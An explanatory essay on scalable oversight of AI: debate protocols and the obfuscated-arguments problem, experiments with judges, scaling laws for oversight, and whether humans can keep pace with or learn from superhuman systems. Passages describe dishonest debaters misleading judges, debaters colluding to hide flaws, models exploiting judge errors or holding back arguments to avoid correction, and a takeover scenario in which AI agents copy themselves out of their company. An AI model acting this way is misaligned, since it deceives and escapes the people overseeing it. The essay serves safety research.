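Irving and colleagues turned the prime-counting idea into a general theorem by replacing the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time. If *H* answers questions alone, it can handle the problems in P. If one AI offers a solution for *H* to check, the pair can handle NP. With an opponent, a claim counts as true if Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further reply, and so on until *H* sides with Alice:

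∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements in order, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The ∀, which a single AI offering solutions lacks, lets the judge accept a claim that no flaw exists without searching for one, because Bob has every reason to point out a flaw if there is one.

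The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which could require unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge applies *H* without error and that the debaters really are opponents. None of these assumptions holds exactly for people and trained networks, and Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy. For human judges, they rest the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

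This may not always hold. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) found that even in simple mathematical models of debate, debaters can have reasons to confuse the judge or stall. Experiments with people revealed a more serious problem.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Irving hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to try out debate with human debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until one appeared that no rule change would stop. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained an error, and neither side knew where the error was. The honest debater could say only that something must be wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a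 flaw would point to it.

This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was false. Suppose instead that Alice supports a false claim with a 100-step argument in which exactly one step is wrong. Finding that step would take more computing than either system has, so Bob can only guess, and he will pick a sound step 99 times out of 100. The judge examines that step, finds nothing wrong and sides with Alice. The 2018 theorem rules this out only by assuming that Bob can find any flaw.

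*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into steps. Bob, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the bad one. Alice then picks a step and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

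If Bob has no idea which of the 100 steps is wrong, 99 per cent is a fair estimate for each. If the steps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. Alice can pick a true step and complain that Bob's estimate is too low, but she gains very little because it is off by only one percentage point. To do better, she would have to know which step was false. A Bob of similar ability could then learn to spot it too, and would give it a low probability.

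The proof of the method uses an idea from cryptography called computational indistinguishability. Two things are computationally indistinguishable if no procedure with a realistic amount of computing can tell them apart. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the right answers. If Alice hides another flaw in the next round, Bob's probability will be off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of steps. With 100 steps, that is 1/10,000.

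But the same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can still assign each a 99 per cent chance of being true and so cast doubt on the conclusion. The guarantee therefore covers only claims with a stable argument, one that survives small errors in the estimates, for instance because several independent lines of evidence support the claim. Scientific and historical claims often have such support. A long mathematical proof usually does not, since one false step can ruin it, but a proof assistant can check every step. Alice must also be able to find the right answers for the guarantee to hold.

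Irving still regards the problem as open because of these conditions. He told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem", and added that any method of scalable oversight could run into it once AI passes the level at which people can supervise reliably. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things developers would need before they could argue from debate that a system was safe. They would also need good human input and some guarantee that training had explored enough of the model's possible strategies, since a model could otherwise avoid correction by never trying its best arguments. Even then, they would have shown only that training rewards the right behaviour.

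### Experiments with human and AI judges

The 2018 paper tested debate only on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that could see a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole picture and chose which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but not fake them. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, and with four, from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

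Later experiments replaced the pictures with text. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a design in which a human judge chooses between two answers to a question while AI systems argue about which is right. Before AI could argue well enough, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. The questions were about short stories that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

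In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters and had software mark which of their quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent. Accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

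In both studies the judges were at a disadvantage because they could not read the story, and a quotation could settle the question much as a pixel could. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the judges, themselves language models, had all the information but were less able than the AIs advising them. Debate still beat a single adviser with a randomly assigned side, but had mixed results against letting the judge answer alone. A superhuman AI would have an advantage in ability, so these results matter more than those about hidden stories.

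Judges also bring their own opinions to a debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single AI. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 for sceptics, so debate helped even people who started out on the wrong side.

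None of these experiments comes close to the conditions that worry Irving. Human debaters can exchange dozens or hundreds of points. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models become less accurate after only a couple of turns, so experiments with them are a poor guide to what long arguments between much stronger systems would be like.

Training adds a further difficulty, because a judge who is usually right can still be a poor one to train against. Irving compares this to Go, where a program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, once a good amateur player, picked up similar bad habits from playing too many weaker people. A judge who is right 88 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 12 per cent of cases, and an AI that trains against that judge for long enough may learn to produce more cases the judge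 gets wrong.

### When the overseer falls further behind

A method that works on today's models may fail as the gap between overseer and AI grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by treating oversight as a game between a weaker AI and a stronger one. They used Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

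*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

At a gap of 400 points, this gives the weaker player about a 9 per cent chance of winning. But a model's general ability differs from its skill at overseeing or at evading oversight, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve of skill against general ability for each role in each game. Skill stays flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once the model has mastered the game.

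They also studied nested oversight, in which a weak system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so adding links does not always help. Under the plain formula above, splitting a gap of 400 into two gaps of 200 raises each link's chance of success to 24 per cent, but both links succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. If overseeing is the easier job and gives the overseer a 400-point bonus, a single link succeeds 50 per cent of the time, a chain of two 58 per cent and a chain of three 56 per cent.

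With the best number of links, they estimated the following success rates at a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden traitor) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (finding a planted flaw in a program) | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the system under oversight becomes stronger. Oversight worked far better in Debate than in the other games, which supports the idea that a good procedure can make up for some lack of ability. Yet even in Debate, it failed almost half the time. That failure rate is too high for a system that could do serious harm, and the rate was far worse in the search for planted flaws. The figures come from games between language models, so they don't directly measure a human overseer's chances of success. They do show that success depends heavily on the task and that the gap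 in ability between overseer and system has to stay small. A sudden jump in capability would therefore hurt this approach as well, because there would be no AI of intermediate strength to help oversee the stronger one.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving and Yudkowsky discussed scalable oversight for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an AI alignment conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), an edited record on the forum LessWrong, shows that they began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, while the listener raised a hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said that making superintelligence safe is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions, or any much like them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

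Irving and Yudkowsky differ less about the danger. Irving told 80,000 Hours that an AI with long-term plans would tend to gather power, because power is useful for almost any plan. He also said that evidence from models below human level may not apply to models above it, and that no current oversight method is certain to work on superintelligence. Irving thinks the right time to slow AI development has already passed. Yudkowsky has argued for similar conclusions for many years.

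Irving's greater hope depends on researchers finding the obstacles early. The obfuscated-arguments problem is a good precedent, since Barnes found it with human debaters years before any AI could argue well. Theorists could then state it precisely and look for protocols that avoid it. If other obstacles show up in mathematical models or small experiments, developers can choose their methods with those obstacles in mind.

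Irving also argues that when models help to supervise their successors, small errors could either shrink or grow with each generation. They might shrink if a model is close enough to good behaviour to bring the next one closer still. Irving wants research into which methods lead to each outcome. That research takes time, and Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years. The safer methods may also be two to ten times slower. If so, companies would be unlikely to use them without government pressure.

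Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* raises two objections to relying on checks. One is that no AI output powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI would be simple enough for people to check before acting on it. This objection is strongest against plans, whose effects depend on a world that the AI may understand far better than the checker does. It is much weaker against mathematical proofs, and Irving's hope of having AI prove theorems about oversight relies on that difference. But somebody would still have to turn the theorems into a working system.

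The other objection is that sufficiently capable AI systems could work out how their opponents reason and agree to cooperate, so that neither exposed the other to the judge. Debate makes their rewards strictly opposed, but that does not guarantee that winning is the trained systems' only goal. Collusion would be unstable as long as each debater gained by breaking the agreement and training kept rewarding those that did. It would be much harder to prevent between systems that had goals beyond the current debate and could predict each other reliably.

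Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, now takes a position between these two. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published in November (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to keep superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to judge that solution with whatever oversight methods they had by then.

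### Questions and standards

Even with a perfect checker, someone has to choose the question. Lean, a proof checker, can verify trivial theorems as well as important ones, but it can't determine which are worth proving. People may also fail to ask about something important because they lack information the AI has. For example, a regulator might ask whether a new drug is safe for the adults who take it, without knowing that the AI's data suggest a risk to children they have later. A debate about whether to approve the drug would work better than one about adult safety alone, because the AI system arguing against approval could win by raising that risk. Broader questions let people rely on AI to find what they have overlooked, but the answers are harder to judge.

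Many important tasks lack a clear standard of success. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of an AI that writes a long report on public policy, which people cannot grade well unless they understand the science and its implications. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have probably been training models on such tasks for some time by having a model criticise the results. He said this works up to a point and then breaks down. AI may therefore become very good at writing persuasive policy reports before anyone can reliably tell which of them are right.

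A policy report is difficult to judge partly because it also has to weigh things that people value differently. If a report considers whether to close a coal mine, a debate can expose a false figure for how many jobs are at stake. The judge must then decide how much those jobs matter compared with cleaner air, and two careful judges with the same facts may disagree.

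## The case that humans will fall behind

Teaching, inspection and checking all work best when AI is only somewhat more capable than the people using these methods. Pessimists expect the gap to grow until none of the three is enough. They argue that nobody can improve human minds nearly as fast as engineers improve AI, and that AI has advantages that people could not gain through study.

### The cyborg horse

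Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. On the book's website, they answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with "No."

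They compare enhanced humans to a cyborg horse built with the technology of 1908 to race Ford's new Model T. A cyborg horse that could keep up with the fastest racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers would learn to build cars long before they could build the horse, even if they had started on it twenty years earlier. The comparison is about which technology arrives first, and human enhancement is still at an early stage. Even if parents could select embryos for much higher intelligence tomorrow, the first of those children would not be adult researchers until the late 2040s.

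A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it, would not need a new generation. The essay *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* (2023) suggests that people might download packages of skills and knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a screen already puts information from the internet into people's heads, because the visual system takes in words very well. At 250 words a minute, a student could read a 200,000-word textbook in under fourteen hours, yet learning the subject takes months. To beat reading, an interface would have to connect new material with the student's existing beliefs and skills. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, scientists are far from understanding how the brain stores beliefs or skills. They add that a partial answer might help AI researchers before it helped anyone build the interface.

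Output has a similar problem. Implants let some paralysed people type and move a cursor, but a healthy person can already do both with a keyboard and mouse. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, sees more promise in the technology, but still discusses enhancement mostly as a prospect and warns about privacy, autonomy and inequality. Autonomy matters especially here because an interface good enough to load beliefs into a brain would give an AI a more direct way to manipulate its user than a screen does. Such an interface could improve what people know while damaging their judgement.

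Even a perfect brain-computer interface might not let humans keep pace with AI. A person might learn to control ten computers by thought, but Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that controls a million and works ten thousand times faster.

They still want humanity to enhance people, because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger even if they could never compete with a superintelligence. Enhancement would take time, and they don't consider it a substitute for halting AI research. Their "No" therefore assumes that AI progress continues unrestrained. If governments stopped AI for several decades, humans would no longer be competing with advancing AI during that time.

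### Speed, copies and shared learning

A digital mind that equalled a good scientist would still have several advantages, so pessimists need not assume that AI will have better ideas than the best humans.

The simplest argument is about speed. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes powerful AI that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the upper end, it would do forty years of work in less than five months. Amodei adds that the physical world may slow it down. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for three years takes three years however fast the AI thinks, and pharmacologists can use that time to study the drug. Mathematics, programming and much of the research that improves AI have far fewer such delays.

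An AI's owner can also copy it. Training a second surgeon takes as long as training the first, but a second copy of a model only needs a computer to run on. Amodei expects that the machines used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each able to work on a separate task. A thousand copies can try a thousand approaches to a proof at once, but if each step of an argument depends on the one before, only a faster thinker will finish it sooner. Copies also share their faults, so agreement among a million copies of one model that a bridge is safe is much weaker evidence than agreement among even a few engineers who trained separately.

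All copies of an AI model can gain from what one copy learns. *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds* compares AI systems to bacteria, which pass genes directly to their neighbours, not only to their offspring. AI systems could similarly exchange code and weights. When a developer improves a model's weights, every copy that receives the new weights has the improvement immediately. People have to teach each other. A specialist doctor has usually spent about twenty-five years in school, university and hospital training, and the next doctor must start from the beginning. Today's chatbots have less of this advantage because a conversation normally leaves a model's weights unchanged. For other copies to benefit, someone must retrain the model, or the copy must leave notes that the others can read.

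The essay also points out that AI can use far more energy than a brain, and that engineers can attach other kinds of hardware to it. People use computers too, but they have to read the results.

### Improving AI directly

AI's most important advantage may be that researchers can change how it learns. Nobody can replace the human brain's learning procedure, but a better training algorithm can improve every model developers train afterwards. If AI systems do the research, they can find such algorithms themselves.

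In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) describes how AI progress could speed itself up. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, each improvement in algorithms increases the number and quality of automated researchers, who then find the next improvement. This loop could slow because new ideas get harder to find and experiments need scarce computing power. Christiano calls the evidence very uncertain but thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design that most language models still use.

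Human learning looks very slow next to AI development. Suppose AI tutors cut a specialist's training from twenty-five years to ten. If developers released a much stronger model every six months, twenty would appear during that training, and the later ones might use concepts that nobody had when it began.

Progress on this scale might still be smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. In the model, AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

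Such a pace makes Tomasik's "soft takeoff" less reassuring, since Tomasik says it would still end with AI thinking too fast for humans to follow. Tomasik thinks digital intelligence will almost inevitably leave biological humans behind if technology keeps advancing. For a while, many AI systems of similar strength might keep one another in check. In the long run, Tomasik thinks a single power would probably prevail, because a computer can reprogram its servants to want to obey it, which no human king could do. Tomasik also thinks an AI with only human-level ability might seize vital infrastructure if it could spread copies of itself across the internet.

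### Christiano's warning

Christiano's recent forecasts are more striking because he defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021. He has led alignment research at OpenAI and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. Speaking as a private citizen in his November interview with Patel, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. He described systems much better than humans at almost everything and said people "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them".

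An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover within the year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers proceeded at full speed. In September he had estimated a 4% chance of losing control within a year and 15% within three years. He said then that such figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member changed his mind because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and because METR, an independent evaluator, had found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

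The takeover he has in mind relies on speed and copying. In Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), a large group of AI agents gains control of the company that built it and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Christiano told Patel that today's risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to detect problems as they begin, so people might miss the early stages.

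By Patel's summary, Christiano gives no current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, but several together might do better. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working and their failures were independent, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one would work. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, since most of the methods depend on judging AI behaviour correctly during training. Developers would also still have to recognise which method had worked. Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more reliable alignment. According to Häggström, Christiano thinks things will probably end badly unless AI systems think of something clever that nobody has thought of yet.

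For now, he wants companies to stop improving the algorithms they use to train models until they can protect them from theft, rather than halt all AI. "I think they should stop that right now," he told Patel. He argues that companies may later need to slow down because a model is dangerous, and that slowing down will be very hard if a rival country can steal the model or the method and carry on. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the internal systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. Fixing this would take at least some months, possibly six to twelve. Christiano admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on one.

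A pause of that length would do little for human knowledge, since a year is a small part of an expert's training. It would help more with judging and deciding. Researchers could test their existing oversight methods on models that were not changing, and governments could start to coordinate, which Christiano also thinks is necessary. The timing is open to dispute. A later discussion between two AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, has the headline quotation "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." On that view, people might not use a pause that came too early.

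Forecasters also disagree. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent, that before 2029 an explosion in AI capability will produce systems more competent than any human expert (reported in Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's middle estimate for the automation of all work is 2040. Patel now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome (*Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026).

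AI's success in mathematics is only partial evidence for the shorter timelines because, unlike checking a proof, judging whether a research programme was worth starting may take months. But even Erdil's longer estimate leaves barely enough time to train one new generation of experts.

### Whether humans have to run the race

The horse comparison assumes that humans must do the work themselves, which those who rely on checking deny. People have travelled faster than any horse for more than a century without running faster, because they learned to drive. On this view, debate and formal proof could similarly let people direct AI without matching its abilities. The argument about enhancement is therefore strongest against the hope that humans can know everything AI knows. It applies to judging AI's work only where the judge needs the same understanding as the AI.

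But a driver can steer a car and see the road ahead. An AI with its own goals might resist correction, people may be unable to tell where its plan leads, and it could act before they had time to respond. The other advantages of digital minds each make a different part of keeping pace harder.

Copying puts most strain on judging, because it multiplies the amount of work to check. Suppose a million copies each work at ten times human speed, and checking a piece of work takes a hundredth of the time that a person would need to produce it. The number of people checking at any moment would have to be

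1,000,000 × 10 × 0.01 = 100,000

The copies work day and night, so checking their work all week would take about 420,000 people on forty-hour weeks. If the copies ran at a hundred times human speed, it would take 4.2 million. Checking only a sample would take far fewer people and works well for common mistakes, but it could easily miss a single act of sabotage. AI checkers could examine everything, but then people would have to evaluate the checkers.

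Direct improvement also makes models harder to judge. People trust a model partly because of its record, and a model that changes every few months never builds up a long one. If each version also differs greatly from the last, a test that caught the old version's faults may miss the new version's.

Speed affects decision-making most, because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns, it would leave no time for long deliberation or trial and error. People can make some decisions in advance, as the stock exchange did with its circuit breaker, and a rule that stops training when a model fails a certain test would work the same way. But people can do this only if they know beforehand what they will have to decide. One question the paper raises is what rights digital beings should have. An AI adviser could set out the arguments in seconds, but a legislature would still need time to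 hear from the public and reach a settlement that people accepted.

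## Whether experts can learn what a superhuman system knows

Much of the pessimists' case is about speed, but a more basic question is whether people could learn what a superhuman system knows even with plenty of time. Most of the evidence comes from chess and Go, where programs have beaten the best humans for years and professionals have studied those programs intensively.

### Moves that experts can follow

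David Manheim, who researches AI risk, distinguishes decisions that surprise experts but make sense to them afterwards from decisions that no human could ever make sense of. AlphaZero's chess moves can look strange, but grandmasters who play through a game can usually see what the moves achieved. But if a treatment reversed ageing through thousands of small interacting effects, doctors might see their patients getting healthier without ever being able to explain why or predict what would happen to them in twenty years.

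Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces by checking all the possibilities. Some of the forced wins take hundreds of moves, and grandmasters cannot explain most of those moves, perhaps because no explanation is much shorter than the full analysis. Manheim replies that these results come from exhaustive search, not from greater intelligence. In a field such as drug design there are far too many possibilities to search, so an AI has to rely on patterns that hold across many cases, which people have a better chance of learning.

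Experts may not be able to learn all of a superhuman system's strategies. In U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans*, the philosopher Karina Vold suggests that people can learn some of an AI's strategies and then work without it, but will always need the AI for others. Vold gives the example of medical imaging, where a doctor cannot learn to scan an image the way an AI does because the brain processes images too differently.

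It can also take years to find out whether people can follow a decision. In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its 37th move in game two astonished onlookers. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Professionals have since studied AlphaGo's moves and tried to draw new rules of thumb from them.

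### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such ideas directly from AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing against itself. They name three possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of using familiar knowledge, and knowledge that no human has. They looked for the last two because nobody can teach a grandmaster to calculate like a computer.

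AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves in a position and estimates who is winning. The search then uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues assumed that when AlphaZero clearly preferred one line to another, some concept explained the preference. They ran the positions from both lines through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Then they looked for a concept vector *v* that gave the preferred line at least as high a score at every step:

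*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

Here *z*ₜ is the list of activations after *t* moves, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a plan that works by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off later. This ruled out many vectors that had fitted the first comparison by chance. Among the rest, they favoured those with few non-zero entries, so that each would capture a single idea.

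The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors correctly ranked about 92 per cent of new examples for a standard set of strategic themes, and about 76 per cent for the measures used by the chess program Stockfish. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a theme could also help it solve more puzzles on that theme. This suggests the network uses these concepts when it chooses a move.

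To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, disagreed about the best move. Most of the resulting vectors were still useless for teaching because they applied to only one position or described something well known. The researchers used two filters to remove these.

One filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the teacher on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

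The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games. In the layer where they did most of their work, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set:

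novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if this figure was positive for every number of directions tested. The filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two in a hundred of the original concepts passed both filters.

A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's own network represents both. This does not prove that no human has had the idea, since a grandmaster might know it well but seldom get to use it.

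### Four grandmasters and their puzzles

The pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first chose moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, but no description of the concepts in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

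Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the natural move was to put a bishop on a good square at once. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more aggressive square, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's position, and then retreated to the good square. In one line, the weakness made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster chose the natural move and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing it. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four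 new ones afterwards.

Other lessons failed, including one on valuing space and active pieces above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but afterwards rejected the right move in another because the opponent could try to hold on to an extra pawn's worth of material. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players learn general principles early, such as bringing the king to safety, and that these principles limit which ideas they consider in a given position.

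All four players improved, but the numbers are very small. The fourth grandmaster's gain was a single puzzle. The test on networks had included a control group, but this one had no grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned that the answer was usually the move that looked wrong. However, the marking was strict. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one, which counted as a mistake.

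The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious and says the results "suggest an improvement". It also labels a concept, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warns that such labels oversimplify. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' argument that people may need new words for what machines know, although these grandmasters learned something without new words.

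### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each one, KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after either choice:

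decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52 per cent chance of winning and the human's 49 per cent, the human's decision scores 97 per cent. By this measure, professional play improved very little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and then improved sharply.

Players also became more adventurous. The first move in a game to produce a previously unrecorded sequence began to come earlier. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves were about 0.6 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the other moves improved by about 0.6 points and the novel ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

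Timing alone does not show that AI caused any of this. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, provides better evidence. South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players have little time for Go and no powerful computer to study it with. Players who were serving when the programs appeared did not improve, while their colleagues did. After open-source programs came out, players with access lost 0.28 percentage points less per move over the first 50 moves, relative to those without. Before AlphaGo, military service had made no significant difference to the quality of players' moves, so service itself is unlikely to explain the gap.

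The same study found that players' decisions hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see only the moves it had played. The improvement came after the open-source program Leela Zero was released in October 2017. Players could then enter any position and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of each move's chance of winning, and its predicted continuation of the game. The researchers conclude that people learn more from an AI's reasoning than from its actions. But Leela Zero also gave players unlimited practice and immediate feedback on their own ideas, and the study cannot separate these benefits from the value of seeing the program's reasoning.

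None of this required anyone to examine the program's internals. Vold makes a similar point about AlphaGo, whose moves players studied without inside information about why it chose them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that models have since become able to explain their moves in English. This might speed up learning further if the explanations match what the model computed.

### Principles or memorised openings

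The 2023 study suggests that professionals did not improve simply by memorising what the programs played. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but when Shin and colleagues removed these, the remaining moves still showed a similar improvement. Players also improved in moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all recorded sequences by move 21. They replied better even when their opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

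The rise in novelty passed similar tests. It appeared among new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the historical record, as if people had already seen them.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a player learns a whole opening by heart. They are less reliable at ruling out memorised corner sequences. Go players often settle one corner at a time, so a position can be new as a whole even though the player has memorised the sequence in every corner. A player can also memorise a program's second choice, which the tests would count as differing from its best move.

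Performance later in the game is a better test, because memory helps less there. Korean professionals improved in the first 50 moves but not noticeably between moves 51 and 140, where they were losing most to the program. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) found a similar pattern in how often professionals played the AI's preferred move, with the share rising sharply for the first 50 moves and much more slowly for later moves. Players therefore seem to have learned something more general than fixed sequences, but it helped them mainly in the opening.

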